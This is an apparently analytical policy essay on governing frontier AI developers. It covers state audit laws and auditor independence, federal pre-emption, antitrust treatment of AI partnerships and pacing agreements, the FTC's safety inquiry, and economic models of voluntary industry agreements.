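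AB 1405, listed as chapter 178 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Among the earlier drafts, the March 2026 version banned conflicts of interest and assigned the Government Operations Agency to handle reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026). A draft summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405* also had a rule about auditors whom the audited company had employed in the previous 12 months.

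How many developers use the voluntary scheme will depend on what they gain from a good assessment. When McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, it offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would attract developers, but it would also give them a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier.

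### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SB 315 forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can choose someone else next year. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to please the developer.

Credit rating offers a fairly clean test of how much it matters who pays the assessor. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was concentrated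 in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. Another change at S&P in 1974 could explain this pattern only if it affected those bonds in particular.

An experiment tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories for a new arrangement. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had been able to comply before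 but had lacked honest audits.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but a judgement about "substantial compliance" is harder to check. Still, the basic design would need few new arrangements. SB 315 already makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering the law, so legislators could have a public body assign auditors and pay them from a similar charge. The main obstacle may be finding enough auditors. Few people outside the leading developers understand frontier models well enough to audit one, and many of those few have probably worked for one of the developers or hope to.

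Who accredits the auditor also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 promises outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them or what independence requires. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. SB 315's ban on financial interests might not cover that firm, since it may own no part of the developer. Desai also warns that a developer may dispute a bad finding or press the assessor to narrow the scope. An assessor who depends on the developer for next year's fee would find it hard to resist that pressure.

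Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. This interest doesn't weaken her point about firms that assess their own work. Her call for minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation deserves more caution, because it could help established firms like hers at the expense of small research groups. She does accept that assessments need people who understand how models behave as well as people trained in auditing.

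### The dispute over pre-emption

Federal law could displace all of these state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject within its own powers. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes President Trump's executive order of December 2025 as aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order works indirectly. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some of the states' federal broadband money, and called for a proposal for a federal law that would displace state AI laws.

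The Attorney General announced the task force on 9 January 2026. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a larger "Super Intelligence Task Force" that takes over its work, according to the National Law Review (2026). The new body will coordinate the civil lawsuits the department brings over advanced AI. It will also advise on proposals for laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

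Without a new federal statute, the department has to argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or with the Constitution. One likely argument is that California cannot in effect regulate companies nationwide, because courts read the Constitution as limiting how much a state may burden interstate commerce. New York's final law covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and MultiState thinks this may help it survive legal challenges. The states can also cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that case was about goods sold in California, while SB 53 also covers what a developer does before it sells anything.

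Congress could settle the dispute over pre-emption, but it has struggled to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 29 September 2026, the day the White House released its accord, senators blocked a bill that would have made federal review of AI mandatory.

### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single national rule is partly about cost. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so each new law adds work even if the model stays the same. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The case is also democratic, because if developers follow California's rules everywhere, Californian legislators are making policy for Texans who cannot vote for them. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can judge some of the risks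 better than a state emergency office.

So far, the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise finds that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Anthropic supported SB 53. Politicians from both parties have also backed these laws. Illinois's SB 315 passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

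The developers' support shows that they can accept these laws, but a law that caps penalties at $1 million is easy to accept. The state laws are similar now but could also diverge. New York's office can add its own reporting rules, Illinois already requires an audit that the other two states do not, and a fourth state might copy none of them. The states accept the argument for uniformity when it favours them, since California and Illinois both bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

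Supporters of state action reply that nobody else is acting. McNerney's office said California was taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling to do so". Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed the two audit laws, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). State politicians gain attention from such statements, but no federal statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework or submit to a yearly audit.

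Much depends on whether a federal law would replace the state rules or only remove them. The argument about cost supports a single national standard, which a moratorium would not provide. Each of the three states already has a procedure for letting developers meet certain state duties by following federal rules that are at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include an equivalent outside audit. If a federal law met those terms, developers would get the single rulebook they want and the public would lose very little. Under a bare moratorium, the public would mainly lose information, because the state penalties are too small to be much of a loss.

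In early December 2026, California's law, SB 53, had been in force for eleven months, and the laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect within weeks. The Justice Department's plans left room for both lawsuits and new legislation. A federal agency could also displace part of SB 53 for a particular company without either, through the terms of a contract, because the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

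## Competition and consumer law

The AI Act and the state laws apply to developers because of the risks their models pose, whereas competition law (antitrust in the United States) applies because of a company's market power. Competition law already covers AI without a new statute. *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, published by Tech Policy Press, draws this distinction between risk and market power. A competition authority is unlikely to pursue a small company just because its model is dangerous, but a dominant company can break competition law even if its product is safe.

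Dominance is not illegal in itself in the United States or the EU, and a company may keep the customers it wins with a better product. But authorities can stop a company from becoming dominant through acquisitions or protecting its dominance with exclusive contracts. In rarer cases, they can break up the company or require it to give rivals access to something they need.

### Mergers and partnerships

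An authority reviewing a merger does not have to prove misconduct. To block a deal, a US authority must persuade a court that it may substantially lessen competition, while the European Commission must show that it would significantly impede competition. The deal must also qualify as a merger. The EU requires a lasting change of control, while Britain can also review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which a minority stake may provide.

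Large technology companies have mostly gained their positions in frontier AI without buying a developer outright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, studied three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and the FTC noted that all three cloud companies also build their own AI models.

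The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff thought the deals might make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and might give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with.

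The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they published their report three days before the Trump administration took office. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) still called the report's significance uncertain. The report does not appear to have led to a case.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similarly feared that companies controlling inputs such as computing power would restrict access to protect themselves, and it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms (Kirkwood, 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*). The CMA examined five AI partnerships in 2024 and early 2025 and blocked none. It found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British sales were too small for the CMA to review Amazon's investment. It also found that Microsoft had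 influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had already concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI.

Most of the cases ended before the authority assessed whether the partnerships harm competition, so the outcomes are little evidence either way. They might also be different today, because Anthropic has grown so much since then that a new investment in it could well meet the British size test.

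Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition and therefore easier to review. The chipmaker agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for the platform, which hosts over three million AI models. Critics worry that Nvidia could make those models run best on its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need the company's hardware to use the platform, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

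By late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials in a wider investigation have also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment. The department had not announced a challenge, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. An authority could make Huang's promise a binding condition. The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for AI chips, without conditions in 2024.

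### Exclusive contracts, access and break-ups

Exclusive contracts, which stop a supplier or customer from dealing with a company's rivals, are often legal. To challenge one successfully in the United States, an authority generally has to show that the contract shuts rivals out of a substantial share of the market. If the charge is monopolisation, the authority must also prove that the company has monopoly power. In the EU, it must prove that the company is dominant and that its conduct could exclude competitors.

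Authorities find it harder to make a company give rivals access to an input. US courts rarely make a company help its competitors. EU law has traditionally required an authority to show that rivals cannot do without the input, that refusing it would eliminate effective competition and that the company has no good reason to refuse. A break-up is harder still to obtain, because the authority must first prove a violation and then justify breaking up the company as the remedy. US courts look for a strong causal link between the violation and the company's dominance, and EU law favours restrictions on the company's conduct where they would work equally well.

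The US search case against Google involved all of these remedies. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its search monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for Google Search and for Google's AI assistant, the Gemini app. He included Gemini, which was not part of the original violation, to stop Google from using the same method to dominate AI assistants. Google may still pay for its products to appear on phones and browsers, but it must give qualified competitors some of its search data, which could help AI companies whose assistants search the web.

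Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The Justice Department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend part of his judgment while Google appealed, and both sides' appeals are pending, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In a separate case about advertising technology, another judge refused in September 2026 to order a break-up and instead put Google under six years of monitoring.

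The ban on exclusive distribution deals for Gemini is probably the most useful competition measure on frontier AI so far, because it applies before the market has settled. But a new developer could rise and fall in the time such a case takes. The US Department of Justice sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, and Google is still appealing.

A dispute over schools may also test the law on tying, which can make it illegal for a dominant company to require customers to take one product with another if this harms competition. Schools that want their pupils to use Google Search must accept AI features they cannot turn off, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The president's nominee to the FTC told senators that the agency took the matter very seriously, though he mentioned a children's privacy law as one that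 Google may have broken. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that on 30 November a group of House Democrats asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate.

### The FTC's inquiry into safety incidents

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry rests on consumer-protection law. An FTC official said it concerned unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes the inquiry from the earlier study of cloud partnerships.

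On 14 October the agency sent the two companies demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as safety incidents and safeguards. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

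The requested marketing materials could help the FTC prove deception. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertised secure testing while its staff ignored warnings, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the internal records. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the July break-in, but the FTC would have to show that the injury was substantial and that consumers suffered it.

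Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has said that companies must be held accountable for harm their chatbots cause. According to Infobae, he also said the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. On that view, a developer could not easily blame an incident on the model.

The FTC has less power to punish than to investigate. When a company first breaches the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC usually has to obtain an order and can seek civil penalties only if the company then violates that order. State attorneys general can act separately, and eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* and Curi.

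The inquiry also covers METR, one of the two groups that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The FTC may learn how much the outside reviewers could see. But the inquiry would do harm if it led small research groups to expect a federal investigation whenever they review an incident.

### AI companies as public utilities

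Some scholars think that case-by-case enforcement will never be enough. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the concentration of the AI industry has its roots in the technology itself. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs little. If training costs *K*, each request costs *c* and the company serves *n* requests, then

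average cost per request = *K*/*n* + *c*

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, answering each request costs one cent, and there are a trillion requests. One company could serve them all at an average cost of two cents per request. If two companies each trained a model and split the requests equally, their average cost would be three cents. When one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than several could, economists call the market a natural monopoly. Governments have often regulated such markets, including railways and electricity, as public utilities.

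Narechania and Sitaraman would borrow several tools from utility law. Structural separation would stop a company that sells chips or cloud services from competing with its customers, and a duty of equal treatment would stop it from favouring some customers over others. They also propose public options, such as computing power supplied by the government. None of these measures would require a prior violation of the law, as a break-up would. The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* makes the narrower proposal of separating cloud computing from the largest platforms and regulating it as a utility.

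The narrower proposal seems easier to defend. Five frontier developers compete with one another, and Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* gives an example that counts against the natural-monopoly argument. It notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded the American leaders' models with a fraction of their resources. Computing power is more concentrated than model development, and most of its largest owners also develop AI models. Separation would therefore remove a conflict of interest, even if it also cut some developers off from their main source of money.

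Equal treatment could conflict with safety if it applied to the models themselves. A railway has to carry anyone who pays, but a developer may have good reason to give a model with strong hacking skills only to customers it has vetted. Regulators could allow refusals on neutral safety grounds, but they would then have to judge whether a developer had refused a customer because it was dangerous or because it was a competitor.

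Utility regulation also tends to protect incumbents. If a regulator limits entry to the market and guarantees a return on investment, the companies already in it have less to fear from rivals and more reason to influence the regulator. The regulator would also find it difficult to set a fair price, since AI products change every few months.

### More rivals and the race

Weakening the leading developers might make AI less safe if it leaves them with more close rivals. Suppose a developer is considering another month of tests, and each close rival has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a better model in that month. The developer's chance of losing the lead is 10 per cent with one rival and about 34 per cent with four independent rivals (1 − 0.9⁴). With four rivals it therefore has more reason to skip the extra tests, even though its model is the same.

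In a July 2026 statement, senior employees at several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They have felt this pressure firsthand, but their employers also benefit if people blame competition for unsafe decisions.

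The example leaves out that being first may be worth less when four rivals are close behind, since customers can soon switch. Competition can also reward safety when customers can see it. A bank choosing between two models, for instance, may pay more for the one that leaks less data. But this reward gives developers little reason to protect outsiders like Hugging Face.

More competition therefore makes safety rules more necessary. If every developer has to complete the same tests, a new rival can reduce a leader's power over prices and access without gaining an advantage by skipping them. A monopoly would face less pressure to hurry, but it would also have more political influence and leave a government with no other supplier.

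### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The developers could also try to ease the race themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers in democracies coordinate their pace, for example by agreeing that a model with certain hacking skills must pass safety checks before further development. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly voiced agreement that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' products filed a proposed class action accusing the companies of an illegal agreement.

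The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including those between rivals simply to restrict output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction, and that a good safety reason would then be unlikely to make it lawful.

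A 1978 Supreme Court decision is a worrying precedent for safety agreements between AI developers. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and left that argument to Congress. A developer might answer that an agreed safety test improves the product instead of limiting output. This defense is more plausible for a shared test than for a shared limit on computing power.

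The subscribers must still prove that there was an agreement. Public endorsements of an essay by several executives are fairly weak evidence, because each company may decide to slow down on its own. They must also show that they lost something. In a separate case, Legal 500 reports, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default contracts had held back innovation, for lack of evidence that better search products would otherwise have existed. It may be just as hard to prove what a faster AI industry would have sold.

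AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson was suspicious of combining regulation with an exemption, which he compared to digging a moat. Officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. The Justice Department's acting head of antitrust invited developers to bring him specific concerns, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

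Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The U.S. antitrust agencies issued such guidance in 2014 for companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, and similar guidance could cover warnings about dangerous model behaviour. Guidance would help less with a joint slowdown because it covers only what the agencies intend to prosecute. Customers could still sue, although a court may find the guidance persuasive.

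Congress could remove most of the legal risk by setting the pace or the tests itself, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not forbid rivals to petition the government jointly, even for a law that would restrict competition.

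## Why a company agrees to limits: bargaining under the threat of law

A company may accept costly limits to please its customers, staff or investors, or because it expects a legislature to impose something worse otherwise. Economists have mostly studied the second motive in environmental policy, where governments around the world signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluters in the 1990s. The economists' models deal with costs and probabilities and include little that is specific to pollution, so they apply fairly easily to other industries.

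### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator who offers a company an agreement while a law is in prospect, and they published a better-known article on the subject in 1998. If the company refuses the agreement, the legislature may or may not pass the law. Let *L* be what the law would cost the company, *B* what it would be worth to the public, and *p* the probability that it passes. (In the deterrence formula, *p* was the probability of a fine.) Refusing costs the company *p* × *L* on average, so it accepts if

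cost of the agreement ≤ *p* × *L*

The government can expect *p* × *B* for the public if it walks away, so it accepts if

value of the agreement ≥ *p* × *B*

Suppose the law would cost the company 100 and give the public a benefit of 150, and that *p* is 0.3. The company will accept an agreement that costs it up to 30, and the government wants one that gives the public at least 45. If the agreement costs as much per unit of benefit as the law, an agreement that costs the company 30 gives the public exactly 45, so neither side gains by signing.

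An agreement can be cheaper to comply with than a law, because the company has more freedom to choose its methods. For instance, a developer might contain a model in its own way instead of the way a statute prescribes. If this makes compliance 20 per cent cheaper, the same 30 buys about 56. The government's minimum of 45 then costs the company only 24, so both sides gain from any agreement that costs the company between 24 and 30.

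But if the company delivers only half of the 56, the public gets about 28. It could have expected 45 from waiting for the law, even with a 70 per cent chance that the law never passes. To match that 45, the company has to deliver 80 per cent of its promise. More generally, if an agreement cuts compliance costs by a share *s* and the company promises as much as *p* × *L* will buy, it must deliver at least 1 − *s* of that promise, so a modest saving leaves little room for broken promises. A government that expected the company to deliver only half could ask for twice as much, but it would have to guess the shortfall in advance.

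A stronger threat leads to a stricter agreement. If *p* rises to 0.6, the company will pay up to 60, which is enough for about 112 at the lower cost. Segerson and Miceli find that this holds generally, and that if the law is likely enough, an agreement can, but may not, reach the level best for society. In her review of the research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) notes that some scholars conclude that voluntary approaches work best when combined with a strong threat of regulation.

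### Why some agreement is nearly always possible

The example assumes that every unit of benefit costs the same, but the first precautions are usually cheap and the last ones expensive. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) show in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* that when each further precaution costs more, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to gambling on whether a law passes, even if the agreement has no other cost advantage.

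Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a law requiring a company to take ten units of precaution. Each unit is worth 15 to the public, and the company's cost is the square of the number of units, so ten units would cost it 100. If both sides wait, the public can expect a benefit of 45 and the company a cost of 30. An agreement that delivered three units for certain would also give the public 45, but would cost the company only 9. The company would accept up to about five and a half units, worth about 82 to the public. If it delivered only half of those, the public would get about 41, slightly less than it could expect by waiting.

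In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, an agreement also saves the government the effort of legislating, which involves gathering evidence and persuading legislators. The more effort the government puts into this, the higher *p* becomes.

This result rests on the generous assumptions that the regulator signs only agreements that are good for society and that the company keeps its word. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge that if enforcement is imperfect, agreements emerge only under some conditions. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers the bleaker possibility that governments turn to agreements as a weak tool when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case *p* is already low, and the company has little reason to offer much. By contrast, *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a legislature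 lobbied by both polluters and environmental groups, and finds that an agreement improves welfare and is more efficient than the quota the legislature threatens. Lobbying therefore affects how much a government can get from an agreement, but does not by itself make agreements a bad idea.

### An agreement can weaken the threat behind it

The company agrees to limits to lower *p*, the probability that the law passes. The basic model assumes that the government drops the law once the company signs, so *p* falls to zero. A minister or president often cannot promise this, because the legislature makes its own decisions. If signing only reduces *p* from 0.3 to 0.15, the company should accept limits that cost it no more than about 18, even if everything it does under the agreement counts towards complying with a later law.

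The public has the opposite worry. The half-kept agreement is worth 28. If *p* stayed at 0.3, the public would still have a 30 per cent chance of getting the full 150 later, and could expect about 65 in all. If the agreement persuades legislators that the problem is solved and *p* falls to 0.1, the public can expect about 40, less than the 45 it could expect before the agreement. A broken promise therefore does much more harm if it has also made a law less likely.

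A company can weaken the threat of a law before any talks begin. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a political campaign to a rival entering a market. Campaigning is costly for consumers, so a company can deter them by improving its conduct just enough beforehand. Suppose a law is worth 150 to its supporters and would cost the company 100. A campaign costs the supporters 36 and has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 45 and they go ahead. If the company first takes precautions worth slightly more than 30 to them, the law would add slightly less than 120. A 30 per cent chance of that is worth less than 36, so they don't campaign. If the precautions cost the company as much per unit of benefit as the law would, it spends about 20 and avoids an expected cost of 30.

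On these numbers the public gains too, since it gets 30 without a campaign instead of 9 with one (45 minus the 36 that the campaign costs). But people have to be able to see what the company has done. If they can't, the company can deter a campaign by making them believe it has taken precautions worth 30 when it has taken none.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms released less as this measure rose. This is decent evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but weaker evidence that they feared a law in particular, because members of conservation groups can also boycott products or support lawsuits.

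Fleckinger and Glachant find that early voluntary action can leave society worse off if the government negotiates afterwards. The company's precautions reduce what a law would add, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one. This lowers *p*, the probability of a law, and lets the company get a weaker agreement. If *p* is fixed and the regulator can influence only how strict the law would be, early action makes no difference to welfare. If the regulator can only legislate, early action improves welfare. A negotiator should be careful about reducing pressure in return for a unilateral promise, though it would be unfair to treat every such promise as a manoeuvre.

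### When several companies have to agree

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company can benefit from other companies' efforts to avoid it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of 100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of 4 on every unit if the firms do not achieve this voluntarily. If both firms take part, they split the reduction equally, but a firm that takes part alone has to make all of it.

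| | Firm B takes part | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes part | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| Firm A stays out | A earns 100, B earns 84 | A earns 64, B earns 64 |

If firm B takes part, firm A earns more by staying out. If firm B stays out, firm A earns more by taking part, because the tax would reduce its profit more than making the whole reduction itself. One firm therefore makes the whole reduction. The regulator still gets its 16 units, but the reduction costs 16 in lost profit instead of the 8 it would cost if the firms shared it.

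Dawson and Segerson assume the tax is certain to follow if the firms fail. If the chance of the tax were only 30 per cent, two firms that did nothing would each earn about 89 on average, more than the 84 a firm would earn by taking part alone. Neither would take part, although each would earn 96 if both did. In this example, a firm will do the work alone only if the chance of the tax exceeds 44 per cent. A weak threat may therefore produce no agreement from an industry, even if it would have been enough to persuade a single company.

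The regulator could insist that every company sign, which stops free-riding but gives the most reluctant company a great deal of power. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the one with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the result. With five leading AI developers, one holdout could set the terms for the other four. Separate agreements avoid this, but each company will then want to know what its rivals have promised.

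### Who knows the costs

A company usually knows its own costs better than the government does. In the first example, an agreement made compliance 20 per cent cheaper, so that spending 30 produced a public benefit of 56. If the government does not know about the saving, it will think 45 is the most it can get. The company can then agree to 45, spend 24 and keep the other 6, and the public loses about 11 that a better-informed negotiator could have won. The company also knows better than the government how much of its promise it has kept, which makes it hard to prove that it has delivered only part of it.

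Officials may know more about *p* than companies do. A minister might threaten to pass a bill she knows lacks a majority, but large companies employ lobbyists who also count votes, so the bluff is unlikely to last. A better remedy is to give the government legal powers to demand information, like those of the European Commission. An official with reliable answers can bargain harder even if she never uses the rest of the law.

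### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme under which companies promised to follow common codes on safety and pollution. The American trade association adopted it in 1989 because of the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it by 2000. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that citizens and governments think are unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Frontier AI is probably such an industry after the summer of 2026.

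In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the American programme worked. They used a federal inventory of factories' reported toxic releases to compare members of the association with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in their line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The whole industry did get cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

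The companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that slowed their progress. Still, dirtier firms usually have more cheap improvements left to make, so one would expect them to improve faster. King and Lenox's comparison also cannot show what would have happened without the programme. If Responsible Care made politicians less interested in a new law, for example, members and non-members would both have felt less pressure to improve.

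Responsible Care is evidence of what happens when companies share a reputation and nobody punishes those who break the rules. A firm that ignored the codes kept the benefits of membership without paying to comply. The program does not directly test Segerson and Miceli's model, because no government was a party to it.

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified Responsible Care's weaknesses in collective action and argued that self-regulation alone was not the best approach. By 2002 the American programme had replaced its codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules, with outside verification, according to the industry's response in the Duke Chronicle. King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline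 their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. In the bargaining model, outside pressure keeps *p* from falling, and outside checks make half-delivery easier to detect.

### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

A US agency normally drafts a rule itself, publishes the draft for comment and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, it first brings the affected companies and other interested groups together to agree on a draft. The final rule is as binding as any other. If the negotiators fail, the agency can write the rule itself, so *p* is much higher than in most talks about a voluntary agreement. The people who bear the harm can also take part in the negotiations.

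The legal scholar Philip Harter argued for this procedure in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, he argued that ordinary rulemaking had fallen into a "malaise" because agencies and companies dealt with each other defensively and at arm's length. Harter thought negotiation would reduce conflict, bring out better information and produce rules faster and more cheaply. Congress endorsed the idea in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Many people consider Harter the Act's principal architect, according to FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*.

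In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) compared how long negotiated and ordinary rules took at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and how often they were challenged in court. The EPA's negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, only a few months less than ordinary ones. Opponents challenged 6 of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with only about a quarter of the EPA's rules overall. Agencies also rarely used the procedure, finishing about 30 negotiated rules in 13 years while issuing more than 3,000 ordinary rules a year.

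Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. He calculated that the EPA's negotiated rules took about a third less time than ordinary ones, and argued that the lawsuits against them tended to be narrower and easier to settle. Coglianese answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had offered no credible evidence that negotiation produced better rules, and that the promised benefits had still not appeared.

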